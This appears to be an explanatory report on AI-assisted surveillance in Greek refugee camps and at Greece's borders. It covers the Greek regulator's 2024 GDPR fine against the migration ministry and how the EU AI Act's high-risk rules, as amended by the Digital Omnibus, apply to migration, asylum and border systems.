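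The behaviour alarms are the most doubtful part of the systems. The original plan included "Artificial Intelligence Behavioral Analytics". In its 2024 assessment, the ministry repeatedly states that the systems contain "No A.I. technologies", yet it describes alarms for illegal behaviour by individuals or groups in the camps' assembly areas. It also promises to comply with the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, which would be unnecessary if the systems had no AI.

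Both descriptions could be partly true. Software that raises an alarm when something moves near a fence can be very simple. Recognising illegal behaviour in a crowded yard is much harder, because people who suddenly start running may be fighting, playing football or getting out of the rain. Computer Weekly's *Greek authorities subject refugees to invasive surveillance* names two Israeli software companies involved in the camps, Viisights and Octopus. Viisights sells software for recognising behaviour on video, so the ministry probably had access to such a product, though this does not show that anyone switched it on or that it worked.

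If the alarms are in use, the ministry's description of them is worrying. Operators cannot find out why the software flagged someone or how likely the flag is to be right. A flag can lead to an investigation even without other evidence. The ministry nevertheless rated the risk to people's rights as low because a human makes the decision. A guard can check an alarm against the video, which is a better check than guards had on iBorderCtrl's score. But a guard who has just heard an alarm for illegal behaviour may mistake a harmless argument for a threat.

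### The ministry's reasons

Fire is a serious danger in these camps. In September 2020, fires destroyed the Moria camp on Lesbos and left thousands of people without shelter. The ministry told the regulator that some camps housed up to 8,000 people and that guarding them without cameras would take very many staff. It said it had tried fences, patrols, better lighting and stronger locks, and that these had worked less well than cameras against theft, arson and vandalism. Residents are the main victims of such crimes, so many may welcome some cameras.

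The ministry says arson and vandalism fell after the cameras arrived, but the regulator's decision gives no figures. The ministry could publish the number of fires in each camp before and after installation, along with the number of residents, since a less crowded camp would probably have fewer fires anyway. Even figures showing a drop would not justify the behaviour alarms, because ordinary cameras might have achieved the same result.

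The ministry justified Hyperion by saying that people had used forged entry permits to hide in camps where they did not live, some to avoid receiving a rejection of their asylum claim and others to avoid questioning over crimes. A fingerprint is harder to forge than a permit, so this is a fairly strong argument for fingerprint checks at the gate, but it does not explain why the same system needs to track clothing.

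The ministry also argued that residents could not complain of a breach of privacy because they are never alone and share the camps with officials and aid workers. This is its weakest argument, because people who live in a camp for months have few other places to talk, pray or argue, and having an aid worker nearby is very different from being recorded.

### The complaint and the decision

In February 2022, the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis, the Hellenic League for Human Rights, the refugee charity HIAS Greece and Niovi Vavoula, an academic who studies the EU's border databases, asked the regulator to investigate. The regulator had learned of Centaur in late 2021 and had already received questions from a committee of the European Parliament. The investigative outlet Solomon had revealed that the ministry designed both systems without the required privacy protections, according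 to its article *Heavy fine for the Ministry of Migration’s surveillance systems* (2024).

The central issue was the timing of the impact assessments, which the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires before risky processing of personal data begins. The ministry signed contracts for Hyperion from 2020 and for Centaur in 2021. It assessed the cameras, drones and fingerprint readers in January 2022, and Hyperion's cards only that October. Each assessment covered only one part of the systems.

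The ministry said its assessors had not known everything the systems could do, partly because the contracts were secret. The regulator replied that the ministry could not use the secrecy of its own contracts as an excuse. The explanation strengthened the case against the ministry, since assessors who do not know what a system does cannot assess its risks. The ministry also pointed out that it was created only in 2019 and that the systems were still in a pilot phase, but neither point excused it from complying with the law.

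The regulator found further faults in how the ministry treated residents:

- On arrival they signed a form consenting to the use of their image and fingerprints, although people who depend on the state for shelter can hardly refuse.
- The form was in Greek and English, which many of them do not read, and the full privacy policies were only in Greek.
- Signs near the cameras said that the ministry passed no data to others, although Centaur had a link to the police.

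For more than a year the regulator asked the ministry for contracts and explanations, and the answers were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. On 2 April 2024 the regulator fined the ministry €100,000 for the inadequate impact assessments and €75,000 for failing to cooperate, and gave it three months to comply with the law. Homo Digitalis (2024) called the combined fine the highest ever imposed on a Greek public body under the GDPR, but it was less than 2% of the €10 million maximum.

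### Why the regulator did not need a victim

Under the GDPR, an authority that starts processing sensitive data without a proper assessment has already broken the law, even if nothing has gone wrong. Whoever runs a system must also be able to prove that it complies, so in Greece the missing information counted against the ministry. In the Canadian cases about Chinook, by contrast, applicants had to show that the software had affected their refusals, after the department had deleted the relevant material.

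A regulator can also act without a complaint from anyone affected. The Hellenic Data Protection Authority noted that camp residents struggle to exercise their rights or complain. It found no evidence that they had suffered material damage, but considered that lack of evidence only when choosing the penalty.

The regulator could not properly assess Centaur's automated functions because the ministry had not explained how the software detects an incident or how operators classify it. The decision therefore does not establish whether the alarms are accurate or whether a camp may lawfully use them. Before the ruling, Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Greek Data Watchdog To Rule on AI Systems in Refugee Camps* (2023) suggested that it could set a precedent for AI and biometric systems in migration control across Europe. The decision set a useful example on impact assessments but did not settle the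 question about AI.

### After the decision

It is unclear whether the ministry challenged the decision in court or met the three-month deadline. The ministry had updated its assessments in January 2024, shortly before the decision, but the claim that Centaur contains no AI comes from one of those updates.

It is also unclear what has changed for residents. The regulator did not order the ministry to switch anything off, so even full compliance could have left every camera and turnstile in place. Residents should at least have received clear information in a language they understand. The project continued, and a contract amendment of January 2025, published by Greece 2.0 (2025), the national recovery plan, shows that Centaur still had money from the EU's recovery fund nine months after the fine.

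### From the Evros to the northern border

Outside the camps, Greece has built a much larger surveillance system along the Evros, the river that forms most of its land border with Turkey. In the early 2000s, police there used binoculars and thermal cameras, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Greece is planning a €40m automated surveillance system*. EUobserver reports that the 192-kilometre border now has AI-equipped drones and a five-metre steel fence along much of its length. Long-range cameras and thermal sensors send pictures to command centres.

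Greece is now copying this system on its borders with North Macedonia and Albania, as Solomon's *Greece a testing ground for smart surveillance technologies* (2025) revealed. According to police sources, a thermal camera is meant to detect someone crossing, a drone to follow the person automatically, and the command centre to alert a rapid-response unit. Vehicles with cameras and drones will cover places outside the view of fixed equipment. Officials expect the system to be fully operational in 2027.

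The northern system, unlike the one at the Evros, is meant to stop people leaving. Germany received more than 25,000 asylum applications in 2024 from people Greece had already recognised as refugees, and Greek officials told Solomon that Berlin was pressing them to reduce the number.

The figures for how much money the main projects involve come from Solomon, except the last, which comes from Madata.GR's *Νέα «ασπίδα» στον Έβρο με σμήνος από drones και ρομποτικά συστήματα* (2026).

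| Project | Cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Evros fence | €100 million | Longer fence and more equipment |
| THORAX | nearly €49 million | Combining army, police and coast guard data, with machine learning to flag threats |
| E-Surveillance | €35.4 million | Automated surveillance of the northern borders |
| Police equipment, mainly for the Evros | €4.6 million | Drones, ground robots and defences against hostile drones |

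AlgorithmWatch found a higher figure of €47 million for the northern system in an earlier budget document. Greece also joined more than nine EU co-funded border research projects in six years, according to Karaiskou. Karaiskou describes one, REACTION, which the Greek migration ministry coordinates and which is meant to provide an "automated picture" of the country's land and sea borders.

EU funding partly explains the enthusiasm for AI. Theofanis Papadopoulos, who manages Greece's EU migration funds, told Solomon that the EU designs its funding calls around AI and electronic surveillance, which gives governments a reason to choose these technologies. In October 2026 the EU added €130 million for drone systems at its external borders, as Euronews' *Νέα κονδύλια 130 εκατ. ευρώ σε συστήματα ντρόουν για τα εξωτερικά σύνορα* (2026) reported. Not all of the new equipment is automated. The purchases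 listed in iefimerida.gr's *Θερμικές κάμερες στη φύλαξη των συνόρων, από την ακτογραμμή έως τον Έβρο* (2026) include boats and about 150 portable thermal cameras to help patrols spot movement in the dark.

### Does the border system work?

Greek and EU officials say the Evros system deters people from crossing. Michalis Chrisochoidis, the minister responsible for the police, says the fence and technology support about 2,000 border guards. A state is entitled to know who crosses its border, and cameras can cover a long river more cheaply than patrols.

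The system could reduce crossings in several ways. Some people may give up, while others may take a boat to the islands or from Libya to Crete. Border forces may also push people back before they can ask for asylum, which rights groups say cameras and drones often make easier. To find out which of these explained a fall in crossings, Greece would need to record what happened after each alert, including whether anyone asked for protection.

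Hans Leijtens, the head of Frontex, argues that advanced technology can save lives. But in June 2023 an overcrowded fishing boat from Libya sank in Greece's search and rescue zone even though the authorities had it under surveillance. The coast guard replies that it has rescued more than 268,000 people in over 6,500 incidents. Solomon calculated that only €600,000 of Greece's EU border funding, or 0.07%, was for search and rescue.

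The faults the regulator found in the camps could easily recur at the borders. Solomon's reporters found broad secrecy clauses in the tender documents for E-Surveillance. The documents set a 15-day limit for keeping daytime footage but no explicit limit for thermal images. Insiders described impact assessments as a box-ticking exercise. The 2024 decision does not cover the border systems, and much police surveillance falls under a separate EU data protection law. That law also requires an assessment before high-risk processing starts, so the regulator could ask to see one before the northern system opens in 2027.

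## The EU AI Act's rules for migration systems

Greece's regulator fined the migration ministry under the GDPR, which covers personal data in general. The EU also has a law specifically on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Authorities may use high-risk systems if they and the makers meet certain duties. Migration authorities don't have to meet those duties yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

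### Four high-risk uses

Point 7 of the Act's Annex III lists four uses of AI by migration, asylum and border authorities, or by others acting for them. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Point | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7(a) | Polygraphs and similar tools | Software that gives a guard a credibility score during an interview |
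| 7(b) | Assessing a risk a person poses, such as a security, health or irregular migration risk | Software that ranks visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay |
| 7(c) | Helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, and related complaints | Software that guesses an applicant's origin from recorded speech |
| 7(d) | Detecting, recognising or identifying people, except by checking travel documents | Face recognition on live cameras at a border post |

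The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But national regulators will probably follow the guidelines. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

Adding human review does not take a system off the AI Act's high-risk list. The European Commission explains that a lie detector is high-risk even if an official makes the final decision, because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This contradicts the main defence of iBorderCtrl's makers, who said that a human would make the final decision.

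The Act exempts software from its high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for an official, improves finished work or looks for patterns in past decisions. But software that profiles people is always high-risk, according to Article 6 as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Most risk scores therefore cannot qualify for an exemption.

The Act covers only software that "infers" how to produce its outputs, a definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Software that follows rules written by staff may fall outside this definition, so such a law might not have covered a decision tree like Britain's streaming tool. Under the Commission's draft, however, if AI calculates overstaying rates for different routes and an ordinary program uses those rates to flag named travellers, the two together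 count as one high-risk system. The ETIAS screening rules could be covered in this way, even though Frontex staff will write them.

Listing a use as high-risk does not make it legal. A border authority that wanted to use a lie detector would still need a law permitting it, as the iBorderCtrl consortium acknowledged. ETIAS will also have to comply with the EU Charter, which the Court of Justice relied on when it limited passenger profiling.

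### The duties and who checks them

The maker of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, train and test it on suitable data, and design it to record logs automatically. The instructions must state how accurate the system is. The authority using it must keep the logs for at least six months and assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. The authority must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, with exceptions for law enforcement.

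The logs could help applicants considerably. Fatemah Mehrara's lawyers in Canada had no such record of what the software showed the officer. Six months is long enough for most people to file an appeal, but many courts take longer than that to hear one.

The Act also lets makers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data would do. The Omnibus gives authorities similar permission, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law does not require authorities to look for bias, but they could use such data to find out whether a visa tool treats ethnic groups from the same country differently, which Canada cannot check directly.

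The rules on human oversight require the maker to enable officials to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Officials must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, according to *Article 14*, the European Commission's page with the amended text. These requirements are sensible, but American detention officers could override their risk tool too, and in New York they almost never released anyone. A stronger rule would require authorities to measure how often officials catch the software's mistakes.

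Makers of most migration systems check their own compliance before launch. After launch, national data protection authorities, or bodies with similar independence, supervise the systems, and the EU's data protection supervisor does the same for EU agencies such as Frontex. Regulators can demand documents, but each country decides whether they can fine a public authority. The Omnibus lets equality bodies obtain documents through the regulator, which must, if necessary, request them from the maker or the public authority using the system.

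### Where the rules are weaker at borders

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not apply to travellers at borders, so border guards may use the software on them if another law allows it.

The Act restricts police use of live face recognition in publicly accessible places, but the European Commission does not count border crossing points as such places. At an airport, the restriction covers the arrivals hall but not passport control. It also normally covers streets leading to the border and nearby forests.

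Another safeguard requires two competent people to confirm a match before an authority acts on it. The rule covers only remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and not an e-gate that compares a traveller with a passport. EU or national law can waive it for migration, asylum and border control by deeming it disproportionate, so a government that finds the second check too slow can legislate to remove it. The rule's value depends on the two checks being separate, because a second officer who sees the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

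The public will also know less about migration systems than about other high-risk AI. Makers and authorities must register them in a non-public section of the EU database that only the Commission and the responsible national regulators can see, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Statewatch's *Annex II* shows that these entries do not have to describe the system's data and logic or summarize the authority's impact assessments. Canada, by contrast, publishes the impact assessments for its visa tools.

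The Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. A drone that the army lends to border guards should therefore lose this exemption while they use it to find migrants. But a government might describe ordinary border control as national security and refuse to show a regulator the evidence.

### The timetable after the Omnibus

| Date | What happens |
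|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's original bans took effect |
| 2 August 2027 | AI components of large EU databases must be in service before this date to get extra time |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk duties start for new migration systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Public authorities' older systems must comply |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of the large EU databases that got extra time must comply |

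An older system is one in service before 2 December 2027. If its design changes significantly after that date, it must comply sooner than 2030.

Legislators postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. Makers who follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard had appeared by October 2026. The late standards are a fair reason to delay the duties on accuracy and data, which are hard to meet without knowing what counts as good enough, but a weaker reason to delay telling applicants that software is in use.

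Authorities that launch systems early also get longer to comply. Germany's asylum office has used its dialect test since 2017 and may not have to comply until August 2030. Greece's northern border system, due in 2027, will get almost three more years if it goes into service before 2 December that year, but will have to comply at once if it launches on or after that date.

ETIAS is one of the large databases, so any of its AI components in service before 2 August 2027 will get the extra time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*. The Omnibus did not change the dates for these databases. The extra time does not apply to the Act's bans, although Verfassungsblog describes one ban as taking effect for these databases only by 2031. Data protection law applies to all these systems in the meantime.

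### Three systems classified

The Commission's draft gives fairly clear answers for a lie-detecting kiosk, a tool that summarises asylum interviews and a detection tower.

| System | Listed use | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Kiosk that flags possible lies to a border guard | 7(a) | Yes |
| Tool that summarises asylum interviews | 7(c) | No, if the summaries are neutral |
| Tower that alerts patrols to people near a border | 7(d) | Yes |

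The kiosk cannot be exempt, because its score directly affects how the guard judges the traveller. It might even be illegal, because the Act bans predicting solely from profiling or personality traits that someone will commit a crime. The European Commission warns that software inferring "criminal intent" from gaze or speech may fall under this ban. A kiosk sold to check whether answers are true would probably be high-risk, but one sold to spot future smugglers could be banned. The maker's stated purpose decides the classification, and sales materials count as evidence of that purpose.

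The kiosk might also need an outside assessment before launch. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and lists it separately among the high-risk biometric systems. Under the Commission's draft, such systems need a third-party assessment even when a migration authority uses them. A maker could reply that the definition doesn't cover lie detection, since a lie is neither an emotion nor an intention. Silent Talker's developers would find this hard to argue because they assume that lying brings stress and sometimes pleasure.

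The Act exempts research and development before launch, but not testing in real-world conditions, which has separate rules. A trial of the kiosk on real travellers would therefore not be exempt, even if it were called a research project. The iBorderCtrl pilots would have been real-world tests.

The interview summariser is the most disputed of the three. The European Commission's page of examples, *Migration, asylum and border control management*, treats neutral summaries as exempt preparatory work. A tool loses the exemption if it assesses credibility, links the applicant's statements to the law, or adds things the applicant did not say.

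Any summary leaves something out, however, and choosing what to omit means judging what matters. The Commission exempts software that sorts a case file into folders only if it omits nothing and does not rank documents by importance. It is hard to see why a summarising tool, which can drop half an interview, should face a looser test. The invented applicant Mariam, whose case was handled under Britain's system, which the Act does not cover, lost her claim partly because a supposedly neutral summary left out her explanation.

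Mariam's summary also contained something she never said, that police held her for three weeks in March. It is unclear whether such a mistake would end the exemption, and the Court of Justice may have to decide. The classification depends on what the maker intends the tool to do, and nobody intends it to add false information. But a maker who knows from testing that the tool regularly does so would have trouble claiming that it only produces neutral summaries.

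A maker who claims the exemption must document the reasons and register the tool, again in the non-public section. The maker does not have to state in the entry which exemption it relies on, so a regulator must request the documentation to find out. If the tool also flags contradictions for the caseworker, the Commission treats the whole tool as high-risk.

Surveillance towers are the easiest of these systems to classify. A tower only has to detect people, not identify them, to be high-risk under point 7, and the Commission specifically mentions towers that prompt a response from border forces. A system used only for search and rescue is not high-risk under point 7, but one also used for border control is, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by pointing out that its cameras are also used for rescue.

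It is less clear which software counts as high-risk inside a refugee camp. Software that follows individual residents and alerts staff would be high-risk, but software that only detects a general disturbance, such as a sudden crowd, would not. Greece's alarms for illegal behaviour have not been explained, so they could fall into either category.

### Bans or conditions

#ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition of digital rights and migrants' groups, called for bans on lie detectors and emotion recognition at borders, automated risk profiling of migrants, and forecasts used to stop people from reaching the EU. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition in border management, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governments. Statewatch's *Automating authority* warns that the spread of AI in policing and border control will reinforce existing discrimination and violence.

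The argument for a ban is strongest for lie detectors. The Act requires makers to test a system's accuracy, but no border trial has produced better evidence than laboratory results from people acting as liars, so a maker could formally meet the requirement with those results. A ban would also spare travellers having to contest their scores individually.

The case for banning all risk profiling is weaker. Authorities have to decide whose application to examine first, and officers who rely on their own impressions also use nationality and age, without leaving a record. Allowing profiling under conditions could make that selection more open and easier to test. But this works only if someone checks the system, which is difficult for the public when the register is secret.

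Governments argued during the negotiations that police and border authorities need to keep sensitive operational details secret. As with Britain's visa profiles, this need can justify withholding the exact combination of details that triggers a flag, but not hiding a system's existence or a summary of its impact on people's rights. The waiver of the two-person check is easier to defend at a small border post with one officer on duty than at a large airport.

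In the 2026 Omnibus, legislators added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, but they left the migration rules unchanged. The Commission must review the list of bans every year, but only Parliament and the member states' governments can extend it.

### Remedies for someone outside the EU

Anyone with reason to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a national regulator. People can also ask an authority to explain what part a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them, unless EU or national law makes an exception. Ana, the invented waitress whose ETIAS application was refused, could have learned from such an explanation that a risk indicator had led to the questions about her job.

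It is uncertain whether the rights to complain and to receive an explanation cover people who apply from outside the EU, as Ana did. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, the Act applies to "affected persons that are located in the Union". Read strictly, this excludes most visa and ETIAS applicants, who are the people these systems mainly assess. A lawyer could argue that the authority is in the EU, that its duties do not depend on where the applicant lives, and that the articles on complaints and explanations do not repeat the restriction. No court seems to have decided the point.

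The answer matters less for duties such as testing and logging, which protect applicants wherever they are. A group based in the EU could also complain about a system on their behalf, without proving that it caused a particular refusal. The regulator must take the complaint into account, but the Act gives the group no right to have the system stopped and the applicant no right to compensation.

For now, Ana's better options are to appeal under the ETIAS regulation and to request her data under data protection law, which covers EU authorities' use of data about foreigners, including those who have never visited the EU. Neither option depends on the AI Act's timetable. An asylum seeker already in Europe has a clearer right to an explanation, but that right covers only high-risk systems, so it will be of little use if the maker has classified the summarising tool as exempt.
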